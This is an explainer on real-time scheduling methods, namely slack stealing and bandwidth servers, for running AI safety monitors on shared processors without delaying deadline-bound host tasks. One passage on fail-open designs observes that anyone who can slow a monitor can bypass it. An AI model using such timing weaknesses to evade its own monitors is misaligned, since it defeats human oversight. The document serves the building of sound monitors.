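# Slack stealing and server-based scheduling for AI safety monitors in deadline-bound systems

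## Deadlines, spare processor time and safety monitors

Slack stealing and server-based scheduling are two ways to run extra work on a processor whose main tasks have deadlines. Both come from real-time scheduling, the field of computer science that studies whether programs sharing a processor will all finish on time. A slack stealer works out how long the main tasks can wait without finishing late, and runs the extra work in that time. A server gives the extra work a fixed budget of processor time, which refills at regular intervals, and the work can run until the budget is used up.

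Here the extra work is a safety monitor, a program that checks another system's inputs, outputs or behaviour and can raise an alarm, block an output or stop the system. The host task is the deadline-bound work that the monitor must not delay, such as a flight-control loop, a robot's motion controller or a language model answering users.

Running deadline-bound tasks and a monitor on the same processor creates a conflict. *Contego* (Hasan, Mohan and colleagues, 2017) describes it for control systems that need protection against intruders. A security check that runs very often can take so much processor time that control tasks miss their deadlines, but one that runs rarely lets an attacker do harm between runs. Giving the check the lowest priority protects the control tasks, but they keep interrupting it, so it detects intruders later.

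### Tasks, deadlines and priorities

A periodic task runs at a fixed interval, called its period T. Many AI programs that read sensors are periodic. Such a program must usually finish with one video frame before the next arrives, according to *Timing Guarantees*, a set of University of Illinois course slides. An aperiodic task can arrive at any moment. If there is a minimum gap between its arrivals, analysts can treat it as periodic and use that gap as T. Each run needs execution time C and has a deadline D, measured from the run's arrival.

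Davis (1995), in *On Exploiting Spare Capacity in Hard Real-Time Systems*, classifies deadlines by the consequences of a late result. Missing a hard deadline is a system failure, while missing a soft one only lowers the quality of service. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, but its lateness does no serious damage. Even a low miss rate can be too high for hard deadlines. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026), a learned scheduler for neural networks met 99.8% of hard deadlines with its runtime safeguard switched off. The paper does not treat this as a guarantee. In a control loop that runs 100 times a second, a miss rate of 0.2% would mean a late result every five seconds on average.

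To guarantee a hard deadline, engineers need the task's worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on the processor time a run can take. Finding this bound restricts how the software can be written. Davis lists limits on loops and recursion, and typically a ban on pointers to functions. The bound for a single instruction is often well above the average, because caches and pipelines speed up most runs but analysts cannot always count on them. Davis also observed in 1995 that components with "intelligent" behaviour often have effectively unbounded worst cases. The remedy in the thesis was to guarantee a simple version with a known bound and treat the cleverer one as optional. A neural network monitor raises the same difficulty if nobody can bound its running time, and it is less clear that a safety check can be optional.

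Dividing C by T gives a task's utilisation, the share of the processor that it needs. The scheduler decides which task runs at each moment. Under fixed-priority scheduling, every task has a permanent rank, and the highest-ranked task that is ready gets the processor. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the ready task with the nearest deadline gets the processor, so the ranking changes. Both normally rely on preemption, interrupting a running task so that a more urgent one can start. Davis prefers fixed priorities, partly because it is generally impossible to tell which tasks will be late when an earliest-deadline-first system is overloaded.

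The rate-monotonic rule, a common way to set fixed priorities, gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods. If every deadline equals its period and the tasks are independent, any two tasks with a total utilisation of up to 82.8% will meet their deadlines. For a large number of tasks, the limit falls to 69.3%. Task sets above these limits may still meet their deadlines, but confirming this takes a more exact test. The rule ignores importance, which is awkward for monitors. A thorough check that runs once a second ranks below every task that runs more often, and in an overload the tasks with the longest periods finish late.

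### Working out a response time

The closer test computes each task's response time R, from arrival to completion, with waiting and interruptions included. For fixed priorities with preemption the equation is

$$R = C + \sum_{h} \left\lceil \frac{R}{T_h} \right\rceil C_h$$

where h runs over all the tasks of higher priority. The brackets round up, so the fraction inside them becomes the number of times that task h can arrive while the task under study is still unfinished. R stands on both sides, so the analyst starts with R = C, computes the right-hand side, puts the result back in and repeats until the number stops changing. If it passes the deadline first, the task can be late.

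Davis gives an example with two tasks, whose times are taken here as milliseconds. Task A has the higher priority, with a period of 8, a deadline of 6 and a WCET of 2. Task B has a period and deadline of 12 and a WCET of 5. Nothing can delay A, so its response time is 2 ms. The calculation for B starts with its own WCET of 5 ms. A can arrive once in that time, which adds 2 ms and makes 7. A can still arrive only once in 7 ms, so B's response time is 7 ms, well within its 12 ms deadline.

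If a monitor that needs 4 ms in every 24 ms is added at the lowest priority, successive estimates of its response time are 4, 11, 13, 18 and 20 ms, where the calculation settles. At the highest priority the monitor finishes in 4 ms, but B's response time rises to 13 ms and B misses its deadline, even though the three tasks together use only five sixths of the processor. The table also gives the results for a monitor that needs 3 ms.

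| Monitor | A's response time (deadline 6) | B's response time (deadline 12) | Monitor's response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 | – |
| 3 ms, lowest priority | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 ms, highest priority | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 ms, lowest priority | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| 4 ms, highest priority | 6 | 13 (late) | 4 |

One extra millisecond of work delays the low-priority monitor's result from 12 ms to 20 ms. The shorter monitor finishes just as B's next run arrives, but the longer one has to wait for that run and another run of A. If a monitor's running time varies, a small overrun can therefore cause a much larger delay.

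The equation also assumes that the processor can interrupt one task immediately to run another, as ordinary processors can. According to *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), most accelerators, such as the graphics processors that run neural networks, leave out the circuitry for this to save power and chip area. If A and B shared such a chip and A arrived just after B had started, A would wait almost 5 ms and finish almost 7 ms after its arrival, missing its 6 ms deadline even with no monitor on the chip.

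### Where slack comes from

Slack is processor time that can go to other work without making a host task late. In the example, 3 ms of slack is available when A and B arrive together, so the 3 ms monitor can run before both, but the 4 ms monitor cannot.

Some slack is time that the designers never allocated to any task. It remains even if every host task takes its full WCET, so they can calculate it before the system runs. Davis calls it extra capacity and puts it at 1 ms in every 4 for tasks A and B. The two tasks leave a third of the processor idle, but the extra capacity is only a quarter because some of the idle time comes too late for urgent work to meet its deadlines.

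Designers allocated the rest of the spare time for a worst case that does not occur. Suppose A finishes after 1 ms instead of 2. A 4 ms monitor can start at once and finish at 5 ms. B runs from 5 to 8, gives way to the next run of A, and completes at 12, exactly on its deadline. So the monitor that made B late in the table now fits. This kind of slack, called dynamic slack, appears only while the system runs. Davis distinguishes it from the related gain that comes when tasks arrive less often, or in a more convenient order, than the analysis had to assume.

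Dynamic slack can be plentiful, since a WCET is usually pessimistic. Giving it to a monitor is safe for the host, which does not need the time. But no designer can promise it in advance, because there is none when the host needs its whole allocation. A host that has trouble processing strange inputs may well be both slow and in need of checking.

### Two guarantees

A monitored system with deadlines therefore needs two guarantees. The host guarantee is that the host tasks meet their deadlines with the monitor present. The verdict guarantee is that the monitor's result arrives before its verdict deadline, the latest time at which it can still prevent the harm. *Predictable Runtime Monitoring* (Zhu, Dwyer and Goddard, 2009) has nearly the same two requirements. The monitor must not interfere with the timing of the monitored program, and the time taken to detect a violation must have an upper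 bound. The paper shows how to calculate the longest detection time under fixed-priority scheduling, and it uses a server to control the budget of monitors that run separately from the program. A follow-up, *Selecting Server Parameters for Predictable Runtime Monitoring* (Zhu, Goddard and Dwyer, 2010), adds a bound on the length of the monitor's queue, which matters because an event has to wait for the checks on everything ahead of it.

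A bound on detection time provides the verdict guarantee only if it is short enough, and how short depends on the harm. The delay also includes more than the response time. If a fault begins just after a periodic monitor has read its input, the monitor cannot detect it until the next run, so detection can take as long as the period plus the response time, T + R. For the low-priority 4 ms monitor, that is 24 + 20 = 44 ms. Stopping the system takes further time. On robots the margin can be very small. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that the delay added by a safety check can make a correct decision useless when milliseconds matter.

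If a late verdict could allow serious harm, the verdict deadline has to count as hard on every run, rather than firm in Davis's sense. On most runs nothing is wrong and a late verdict does no harm, but nobody can tell beforehand which runs those are.

### Blocking and parallel monitors

A blocking monitor holds back an output until its check is complete. A parallel monitor runs alongside the host system, and stops the system or cuts off the output if it finds a problem. Developers of language-model products already choose between the two. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to building AI agents, recommends blocking checks on user requests where starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. For replies sent to the user in pieces, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes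 a default mode that holds each piece until it has been scanned, and an asynchronous mode that doesn't wait for the scan.

A blocking monitor adds the time for its check to the host's own response time, and slack that covers an occasional check may be far too small for one on every output. If every output of A needs a 3 ms check before release, run at A's priority, A's output is ready after 5 ms, which is inside its deadline. But the check now runs every 8 ms instead of every 24 ms, and B's response time rises to 15 ms, well past its 12 ms deadline. The longest check on every run of A that still lets B meet its deadline is 1.5 ms.

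A parallel monitor lets the host continue without waiting for a verdict, though it still uses processor time if the two share a chip. But the host may already have acted by the time the verdict arrives. A chat service can cut off a reply halfway, but the user keeps the text that has already appeared. Li and colleagues point out that no filter can correct a robot's unsafe movement after the fact.

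With either design, the system may have to act before the monitor returns a verdict. A fail-open system then proceeds, while a fail-closed system stops or withholds the output. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI Service, described a fail-open rule. If the filter was down or could not finish in time, the request completed unfiltered, and the response included an error message that developers could check for. OpenAI's guide advises that agents doing cybersecurity work should fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

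When the monitor is slow, a host that fails open stays on time but releases the output unchecked, so anyone who can slow the monitor can also bypass it. A host that fails closed releases nothing unchecked, but it is late whenever the monitor is. In a chat service that means a missing reply, but in an aircraft it could mean a missing control command, which is itself a hazard, so failing closed makes sense there only with a safe fallback.

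### How far the idea has been taken

Researchers have used slack for security checks for some years. *A Design-Space Exploration for Allocating Security Tasks in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2017) runs them at the lowest priority, in the time the control tasks leave free, and adjusts how often each check repeats so that the whole set fits. *NAPER* (2025) protects neural networks against bit flips, which are hardware faults that change stored values. Its scheduler adds fault-detection and inference tasks only while their combined worst-case times fit into the time left before a soft deadline. Those worst-case times are the longest observed in practice, so a later run could exceed them.

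As of December 2026, no published system appears to apply slack stealing to the filters that check a language model's output. The most similar systems use slack in language-model serving for other purposes. *Tropical* (2026) defines slack as the gap between a service's actual performance and its target, and uses it to process the prompts of waiting requests. *ROSE* (2026) uses slack to run rollouts, the trial runs that supply data for reinforcement learning. At each scheduling step, ROSE estimates how much delay users' requests can still tolerate, takes the smallest value among the prompts waiting for processing, and admits rollout work only if that leaves room.

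A safety classifier could in principle replace the rollouts without weakening the protection of users' requests, but there would be no guarantee that its verdict arrives in time. Rollouts can wait until a busy hour has passed, whereas a filter has to deliver its result before the user sees the text. ROSE also relies on measured running times, so even its protection of users' requests rests on estimates.

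Work on the filters has mostly tried to make them fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) gives its filter a separate serving setup and a target of under 100 ms for 90% of calls, with no limit for the other 10%. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) runs filters in parallel with the model and finds that, on average, they keep pace with its output. Formal timing analysis has begun on the host's side. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi that applies response-time theory to the deadlines for a language model's first and later tokens, the short pieces of text it produces one at a time.

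## The slack stealer of 1992

Lehoczky and Ramos-Thuel introduced slack stealing in *An Optimal Algorithm for Scheduling Soft-Aperiodic Tasks in Fixed-Priority Preemptive Systems* (1992). They wanted to finish extra work as early as possible on a processor whose host tasks are periodic, have hard deadlines and run at fixed priorities. At the time, designers either ran such work in the background, when no host task was ready, or gave it a server. Processor time also comes free when host tasks arrive at convenient moments, but Davis points out that the earlier methods could use this time only in the background. It can amount to 31% of the processor's capacity, though about 12% is more typical.

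In the examples below, the extra work is a monitor's safety check.

### Computing the slack

Before the system starts, the designers map out the host tasks' schedule up to the least common multiple of their periods, when the pattern of arrivals begins to repeat. For each job (one run of one task), they calculate how much extra work the processor could do between time zero and the job's deadline without making the job late, and store the result in a table. The calculation allows the full WCET for the job and for everything of equal or higher priority that comes before it. It ignores lower-priority tasks because they cannot delay the job.

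While the system runs, the scheduler keeps a set of counters. One of them, W, adds up the extra work done so far. Each priority level i also has an inactivity counter, I<sub>i</sub>, for the time when the processor was idle or running host tasks of lower priority than i. This time counts against task i because its deadline came closer while the processor did no work at its level or above. To find how much more extra work task i can tolerate, the scheduler takes the table entry A<sub>i</sub> for the task's next unfinished job and subtracts both counters. The slack is the smallest result over all the host tasks:

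$$S = \min_{i}\,(A_i - W - I_i)$$

S accounts for every host task, so the check can run at the top priority for S units of time without making any of them late. The check needs that priority to finish early, because a host task could interrupt it at any lower one. When S reaches zero, the scheduler stops the check and returns to the host tasks in their usual order.

### A check that arrives at 5.5 ms

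Lehoczky and Ramos-Thuel give an example with two host tasks, with times taken here as milliseconds. Task 1 needs 1 ms in every 4 and has a deadline of 1 ms, so it must run the moment it arrives. Task 2 has a lower priority, needs 3 ms in every 6, and has a deadline of 6 ms. The pattern repeats every 12 ms, so the table has five entries.

| Job | Arrives | Must finish by | Extra work tolerated since time 0 |
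|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, first job | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 1, second job | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Task 1, third job | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Task 2, first job | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Task 2, second job | 6 | 12 | 3 |

For example, the last entry is 12 ms minus the time for three runs of task 1 and two runs of task 2, or 12 − 3 − 6 = 3 ms.

Suppose the monitor requests a 2 ms check at 5.5 ms and no check has run before. Task 1 has finished two jobs, so its current entry is 6. The processor has spent 3 ms on task 2 and 0.5 ms idle. Subtracting this 3.5 ms of inactivity at task 1's level leaves 2.5 ms. Task 2 has finished one job, so its entry is 3. Only the 0.5 ms of idle time counts against it, which also leaves 2.5 ms. The check therefore fits, so it starts at once and finishes at 7.5 ms. Task 2 arrives at 6 ms, runs from 7.5 to 8 ms, when task 1 preempts it, and completes at 11.5 ms, just inside its deadline.

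If the same check ran in the background, it would get half a millisecond before task 2 arrives at 6 ms, then wait until 10 ms and finish at 11.5 ms. Slack stealing delivers the verdict 4 ms earlier, and the host still meets every deadline. But task 2 now finishes at 11.5 ms instead of 10 ms. The method protects only deadlines, so a host whose results are more useful when they come early loses some of that usefulness.

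A slightly longer check can finish much later. A 2.5 ms check would use all the slack and finish at 8 ms. A 3 ms check would lose the processor at 8 ms, wait while both host tasks catch up, and finish at 13.5 ms.

### Response times in simulation

Lehoczky and Ramos-Thuel simulated sets of ten periodic tasks that used 40% or 70% of the processor. They compared slack stealing with background service, a polling server and a sporadic server. A polling server checks for waiting work at fixed intervals and loses its budget if it finds none, while a sporadic server keeps its budget until work arrives. Slack stealing gave the shortest average response times. Over a wide range of loads, these were close to the response times the extra work would have on a dedicated processor, which no scheduler on a shared processor can beat.

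They cannot stay close at every load. If host tasks take 70% of the processor and extra work takes 25%, a processor dedicated to the extra work would be idle three quarters of the time, but the shared one is 95% busy and a queue builds up.

Davis compares the methods on tasks A and B from the previous section, with four extra requests that need 1 ms each on average. The mean response time is 6.4 ms when the requests run in the background, 5.3 ms with a polling server and 2.1 ms with a sporadic server. With slack stealing it is 1.0 ms, so none of the requests has to wait.

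A safety check needs a limit on its longest response time, which an average does not provide. In the example with tasks 1 and 2, the 2 ms check takes 2 to 7 ms with slack stealing, depending on when it arrives, as long as nothing else uses the slack. With background service, it takes 2 to 11 ms. If the verdict is due 5 ms after the request, slack stealing meets the deadline more often than background service, but not always.

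### In what sense the method is optimal

Lehoczky and Ramos-Thuel presented their algorithm as optimal, meaning that it gave the shortest response times of any method that meets the host deadlines. Tia, Liu and Shankar (1996) later proved, in *Algorithms and optimality of scheduling soft aperiodic requests in fixed-priority preemptive systems*, that no algorithm can guarantee the host deadlines under fixed priorities and also minimise the response time of every extra request.

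The two results are consistent if the claim of optimality is narrowed. Davis proves that, at any moment, slack stealing finds the longest uninterrupted time for which extra work can safely run from then on. A check that fits within this time, such as the 2 ms check at 5.5 ms, runs without interruption, so no algorithm could finish it sooner. But when a check does not fit, using the slack immediately can be a mistake.

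In an example from Davis, a 3 ms check arrives at time 0, together with a low-priority host task that needs 2 ms and must finish by 6 ms. At 2 ms a high-priority host task arrives, which also needs 2 ms and must finish by 7 ms. If the check starts at once, it has to stop after 2 ms, because the low-priority task must wait for the high-priority one and still finish by 6 ms. The check then runs its last millisecond from 6 to 7 ms. If the low-priority task goes first, the check can run without a break from 2 to 5 ms.

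Fixed priorities cause the problem here because they put the host task with the later deadline first. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the check could run from 0 to 3 and both host tasks would still be on time. *An optimal algorithm for scheduling soft aperiodic tasks in dynamic-priority preemptive systems* describes a method that does give the shortest response times for schedulers of that type.

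Tia (1995), in *Utilizing slack time for aperiodic and sporadic requests scheduling in real-time systems*, separates calculating slack from deciding when to use it and how much to use. Tia, Liu and Shankar offer two algorithms for that decision. One finishes the request at the head of the queue as early as possible, and the other clears the whole queue as early as possible. The designer of a monitor with several checks waiting would have to choose between them.

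If running times vary, delaying a check can make it finish later than starting it at once. In Davis's example, a check that needs only 2 ms finishes at time 2 if it starts at once and at time 4 if it waits. If the check needs its full 3 ms but the high-priority task takes 1 ms instead of 2, the check finishes at time 4 if it starts at once and at time 5 if it waits. Davis concludes that only a scheduler that knew the future could always choose correctly. If the host or the monitor is a neural network, running times may be hard to predict, so starting at once is a reasonable default.

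### What it costs to find the slack

The table needs an entry for every job until the pattern of arrivals repeats. For three tasks with periods of 10, 20 and 50 ms, the table has 17 entries. If the periods are 11, 19 and 51 ms, the pattern takes more than ten seconds to repeat and the table grows to 1,739 entries. The table also depends on exact arrival times, so every host task must be strictly periodic. It does not cover tasks that sometimes start late or that lock data they share with other tasks.

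*Scheduling slack time in fixed priority pre-emptive systems* (Davis, Tindell and Burns, 1993) replaced the table with a run-time calculation. For each host task, the scheduler looks ahead to the task's next deadline. It uses a version of the response-time equation to find when the current stretch of work at that priority or higher will end. It then adds the idle gap that follows to the slack, and repeats until the deadline. The calculation assumes that each task arrives as early as it can, so it also works for sporadic tasks, which have a minimum gap between arrivals but no fixed period.

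Sporadic tasks require a change to the rule for running checks. A task that cannot wait at all, like task 1, could arrive at any moment but might not arrive for a long time. If the scheduler required slack at every level, such a task could block all checks in the meantime. Under the revised rule, the scheduler places the check just above the highest-ranked host task that is ready to run and requires slack only at that task's level and below. If the urgent task arrives, it interrupts the check.

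The exact calculation is slow. Its running time grows with the square of the number of host tasks, and with sporadic tasks the scheduler might have to repeat the calculation at every tick of the clock, which Davis considers infeasible. In the thesis, Davis therefore develops approximations that never overestimate the slack. They keep the host safe, but the monitor may wait longer than necessary. In an example with four tasks, a quick estimate gives 5 ms of slack and a refined one gives 6 ms, while the exact figure is 7 ms.

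One approximation uses a short table for each task, listing a safe amount of slack for each possible time to its next deadline. Limiting these tables to 100 entries made almost no difference to response times. A second approximation recalculates a task's slack each time the task finishes a job. For strictly periodic hosts, it came close to the exact method in simulation. On a 33 MHz Intel 486 processor, the recalculation took 0.11 ms for the tenth-ranked task and 0.54 ms for the fiftieth. Davis considered this method worthwhile for systems with fewer than about 30 host tasks.

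When half or more of the host tasks were sporadic, both approximations did no better than background service. If a task does not arrive when it first could, the estimate of its slack soon falls to zero, and the scheduler does not correct it until the task next finishes a job. To fix this, Davis recalculated the slack for all tasks at regular intervals, roughly as often as the most frequent host task can arrive. This took 0.6 ms for 10 tasks and 13.3 ms for 50. Another version recalculates the slack in slack time, so that the recalculation cannot delay the host. It worked well until the processor was about 90% busy.

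Slack scheduling has since reached commercial avionics, in the Deos operating system from DDC-I (2024). A language-model service is a harder case than any Davis simulated. Its users can send requests with no minimum gap between them, so the scheduler has no earliest next arrival time from which to calculate slack.

### Reclaiming unused time

If a host task finishes early, the scheduler adds the time saved to the slack at that task's level and at every lower level. Higher-ranked tasks gain nothing, because they would not have waited for that task. The scheduler can sometimes add the time before the task finishes. Davis describes tasks whose inputs show at the start that a run will be short, and tasks with marked points where the scheduler can compare the time used so far with the worst case.

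A monitor benefits only if it has work waiting when processor time becomes free. Suppose the first job of task 2 takes 2 ms instead of 3, leaving the processor idle from 3 to 4 ms. A check that is already waiting can use that millisecond, but one that arrives at 5.5 ms still has 2.5 ms of slack available, as before.

### What the analysis assumes

The 1992 analysis assumes that switching between tasks and the scheduler's own calculations take no time. Davis adds the switching time to the analysis. A check may interrupt a host task only if the slack exceeds the time needed for two switches, and it must stop while enough slack remains to switch back. This matters most for short checks. If each switch takes 0.1 ms, a 0.2 ms check uses 0.4 ms of slack.

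Like the response-time equation, the analysis assumes instant preemption, which most accelerators lack. If a monitor runs on a graphics processor in uninterruptible pieces, the scheduler may start a piece only when there is enough slack to finish it. Davis has a similar rule for shared data, under which extra work may lock data it shares with host tasks only if there is enough slack for it to finish using the data. A monitor that locks the host's data while reading it would have to follow this rule.

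A third assumption is that no task suspends itself, for instance to wait for a disk, a network or another chip. The calculation assumes that an unfinished host task is either running or waiting for other work on the same processor. A control program waiting for an accelerator to process an image is doing neither. Its deadline comes closer while its remaining work stays the same, so the scheduler can overestimate the slack. If the monitor also suspends itself, perhaps to query a classifier on another machine, its slack may be gone when it resumes.

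Finally, the designers must know the WCET of every host task. If the figure is too low, slack stealing can turn a harmless overrun into a missed deadline. Suppose the second job of task 2 takes 4 ms instead of 3. With no monitor, it would finish at 11 ms, before its deadline at 12 ms. With the 2 ms check at 5.5 ms, it receives only 3.5 ms of processor time by its deadline and finishes late. Background checks would not have caused this, because they never take time from a host task that is ready to run.

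The host guarantee does not depend on the monitor's WCET, because the scheduler stops the check when the slack runs out, even if the check is unfinished. This makes slack stealing attractive for neural-network monitors whose running time nobody can bound, but without that bound, nobody can guarantee when the verdict will arrive.

### Checks with a hard deadline

The scheduler can run an admission test when extra work with its own hard deadline arrives. In Davis's version, it calculates how much processor time the new check can get before its verdict deadline, given all the higher-ranked work. If that time covers the check's WCET, the scheduler tests whether every lower-ranked host task and previously accepted check has at least that WCET in slack. If they all do, it accepts the new check and deducts the WCET from their slack. Otherwise it refuses the check. With tasks 1 and 2, a 2 ms check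 that arrives at time 0 cannot rank above task 2, which has only 1 ms of slack. Below task 2, it gets 1 ms of processor time at 5 ms and another at 10 ms, so it passes if its verdict is due at 11 ms and fails if it is due sooner. The test is cautious here, since ordinary slack stealing would finish the same check at 7 ms.

A refusal is useful in itself. The system can start its fallback at once, instead of waiting until the verdict deadline has passed.

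Such tests are easy to get wrong. Davis reports that the first version by Thuel and Lehoczky, who devised the original algorithm, could accept requests that then missed their deadlines, and that their 1993 correction had the same fault. *Algorithms for Scheduling Hard Aperiodic Tasks in Fixed-Priority Systems Using Slack Stealing* (Thuel and Lehoczky, 1994) then gave an exact test. Anyone who writes a new version for a safety monitor should check it very carefully, since even specialists made this mistake twice.

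*Slack Stealing Job Admission Control* (Atlas and Bestavros, 1998) describes a scheduler for jobs of varying length. Each task has a guaranteed amount of time in every period. The scheduler accepts any job that fits within this amount, and accepts a longer one only if the slack available at that moment covers the rest. It does no work on jobs it refuses. In simulations that ignored overheads, it consistently did better than plain rate-monotonic scheduling when the system was overloaded. A monitor could use it to guarantee its ordinary checks and run longer ones only when there is enough slack. But the scheduler has to know how long each job will take when the job arrives. Atlas and Bestavros suggest interrupting any job that exceeds its declared time, which protects the other tasks but leaves the monitor without a verdict.

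### No minimum for the monitor

An accepted check has a guarantee, but the scheduler need not accept any. Slack stealing reserves no time for the monitor, which gets only what the host tasks can spare, and a change to the host can reduce that time without warning. Suppose a software update raises the WCET of task 2 from 3 to 4 ms. Tasks 1 and 2 still meet every deadline, so the host would pass a timing test. But the slack falls from 3 ms to 1 ms in every 12, and the longest response time of the 2 ms check rises from 7 to 19 ms. A second monitor using the same slack would increase that response time further.

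A scheduler that gives each task a reservation and shares out the leftover time still guarantees a task nothing beyond its reservation, as Lin and Nutt (2009) point out in *Impact of Non-stationary Workload on Resource Reservation Based Slack Reclamation*.

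## Servers that reserve time for a monitor

A server reserves processor time for a monitor, which might get none under a slack stealer. The server gives the monitor a budget Q in every period P, and designers count that budget as used when they check that the host tasks will meet their deadlines. Linux provides such servers through its SCHED_DEADLINE scheduling class, whose rules grew out of simpler servers from the 1980s and 1990s.

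### Polling, deferrable and sporadic servers

If the host tasks have fixed priorities, the server gets a priority too, often the highest. The early designs differ in how they refill the budget and in what happens to it when the monitor is idle.

A polling server loses its budget if no check is waiting at the start of a period, so a check that arrives a moment later waits almost a full period to start. A check that fits within one budget still finishes within two periods, according to *Fixed-Priority Servers* (Buttazzo, 2011).

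A deferrable server keeps unused budget until the end of the period, so a check that arrives mid-period can start at once. The server refills its budget at the start of each period, even if the monitor has just used up the previous one. A sporadic server also keeps unused budget, but it doesn't restore the time a monitor uses until one period after that use began.

Suppose each server has the highest priority and a budget of 2 ms in every 10 ms. The first check arrives at 8 ms and needs 4 ms.

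| Server | When the check runs | Response time | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | 10–12 and 20–22 ms | 14 ms | 2 ms |
| Deferrable | 8–12 ms | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| Sporadic | 8–10 and 18–20 ms | 12 ms | 2 ms |

The deferrable server delivers the verdict soonest, but it uses two budgets back to back, which keeps the host off the processor for 4 ms. An ordinary periodic task of the same size and priority would run at the start of each period, so the host would always have 8 ms between the task's runs.

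Buttazzo gives an example in which this difference makes a host task miss its deadline. A high-priority task that needs 2 ms in every 4 can share the processor with a host task that needs 2 ms in every 5 without either missing a deadline. If a deferrable server with the same budget and period replaces the high-priority task, it can hold its budget from 8 ms, start using it at 10 ms, refill at 12 ms and run until 14 ms. The host job that arrived at 10 ms then has only 1 ms before its deadline to do 2 ms of work.

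Designers therefore have to make a deferrable server smaller. If many host tasks together use 60% of the processor, a standard test allows a sporadic server 10% but a deferrable server only 7%. If they use 30%, the limits are 48% and 38%. Sprunt, Sha and Lehoczky, who devised the sporadic server, proved that it can replace a periodic task of the same size without making any host task late. But the monitor waits longer for its refills, and in Buttazzo's simulations, average response times were slightly longer with the sporadic server than with the deferrable one.

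### The constant bandwidth server

The constant bandwidth server works under earliest-deadline-first scheduling. Abeni and Buttazzo published it in 1998 for multimedia programs, whose running times vary too much for a WCET to be useful. *Resource Reservation in Dynamic Real-Time Systems* (Abeni, 2004) explains that critical tasks get guarantees based on their worst-case times, while multimedia programs get service based on their average needs. A monitor budgeted for its average needs would leave the host's deadlines safe, but its verdict could be late whenever a check took longer than usual.

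*Dynamic priority servers*, another chapter of Buttazzo's textbook, sets out the rules. The server has a remaining budget c and a deadline d, and the scheduler treats the current check as due at d. As the check runs, c falls by the time used. The other rules are:

- If a check arrives at time t and the server is idle, the server compares c with (d − t) × Q/P, its share of the time left before d. If c is at least that large, the server sets d to t + P and refills c to Q. Otherwise it keeps both values.
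- If a check arrives while another is unfinished, it joins a queue.
- When c reaches zero, the server refills it to Q at once and postpones d by P.

The arrival rule stops the monitor from keeping leftover budget and using it just before an old deadline, when the monitor would take more than its share. Postponing the deadline protects the host from long checks, because a check that has used up its budget can continue, but host tasks with earlier deadlines run first.

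In the chapter's example, with times taken here as milliseconds, the host needs 4 ms in every 7 and the server has a budget of 3 ms in every 8. A 4 ms check arrives at 3 ms, when the server is idle, and its deadline is set at 11 ms. The check starts at 4 ms, when the host's first run finishes, and uses up the server's budget at 7 ms. The server then refills its budget and moves the check's deadline to 19 ms. The host's second run, due at 14 ms, goes first and finishes at 11 ms. The check finishes at 12 ms, with 2 ms of budget left.

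Another check arrives at 13 ms. The server's share of the 6 ms before its deadline is 2.25 ms. Its remaining budget of 2 ms is less than that, so it keeps that budget and its current deadline. If the check had arrived at 14 ms, the share would have been 1.875 ms, which is less than the remaining 2 ms, so the server would have received a new budget of 3 ms and a deadline of 22 ms.

These rules give the server its isolation property: its demand never exceeds Q/P of the processor, however long the checks take and however often they arrive. If every host task's deadline equals its period, all host tasks meet their deadlines as long as their total utilisation plus Q/P is at most 1. In the example, the sum is 4/7 + 3/8, or about 95%. The test does not require the check's WCET, so designers can apply it to a neural-network monitor whose running time nobody can bound. But the server does not isolate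 its checks from each other, so one slow check delays every check queued behind it.

The total bandwidth server, a simpler design, gives each check a single deadline calculated from its declared WCET. In simulations with the host using 70% of the processor, lateness was slightly lower with this server than with the constant bandwidth server. But it has no budget to enforce, so a check that runs longer than declared can make host tasks late. This makes the server unsuitable for a monitor with no reliable WCET.

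The constant bandwidth server refills its budget as soon as it runs out, so a check can also use otherwise idle processor time. With a budget of 2 ms in every 10 ms, a 13 ms check that starts at time 0 on an otherwise idle processor finishes at 13 ms. By then the server has postponed its deadline to 70 ms, and the next check inherits that deadline. Suppose a 2 ms check arrives at 14 ms, together with a host task that needs 40 ms and is due at 69 ms. The host task runs first because its deadline is earlier, and the check finishes at 56 ms, 42 ms after it arrived.

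### Linux's deadline class

A program that joins SCHED_DEADLINE requests a runtime (its budget), a period and a deadline. *Deadline Task Scheduling*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives almost the same arrival rule as Abeni and Buttazzo's server, and Linux applies it whenever the program wakes up. The main difference is that when the budget runs out, Linux throttles the program, so it cannot run again until its current deadline. The kernel then refills the budget and moves the deadline one period later.

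Researchers call a server that waits like this a hard constant bandwidth server. *Constant Bandwidth Servers with Constrained Deadlines* (Casini, Abeni and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a common way to mix hard and soft tasks on one system. Waiting keeps the server's deadline from drifting far into the future, but it can leave idle time unused. On an otherwise idle core, the 13 ms check would run for 2 ms at the start of each period and finish at 61 ms instead of 13 ms.

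Before Linux accepts a program into the class, it divides runtime by period for each program already in the class and adds up the results. By default, the total must stay below 95% of the available processor time, which leaves at least 5% for everything else. An administrator can switch off this admission test, but then the kernel can no longer guarantee that programs receive their runtime.

A program that passes the test can still miss deadlines. To finish every run on time, it needs a runtime at least as long as its WCET and a period no longer than the shortest time between its wake-ups. Its deadline should equal its period, because the test doesn't account for shorter deadlines. Suppose three programs each need 2 ms in every 10 ms, due within 4 ms of waking. Linux accepts them because they use only 60% of a core, but if they all wake together on that core, only two can finish on time.

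When tasks can move between cores, a group of very short tasks can delay one long task past its deadline, even if all the tasks together need little more than the capacity of one core. According to the documentation, lateness still has an upper bound, but such a bound is not enough for a host task with a hard deadline. Administrators can restore the deadline guarantee by tying each task to one core.

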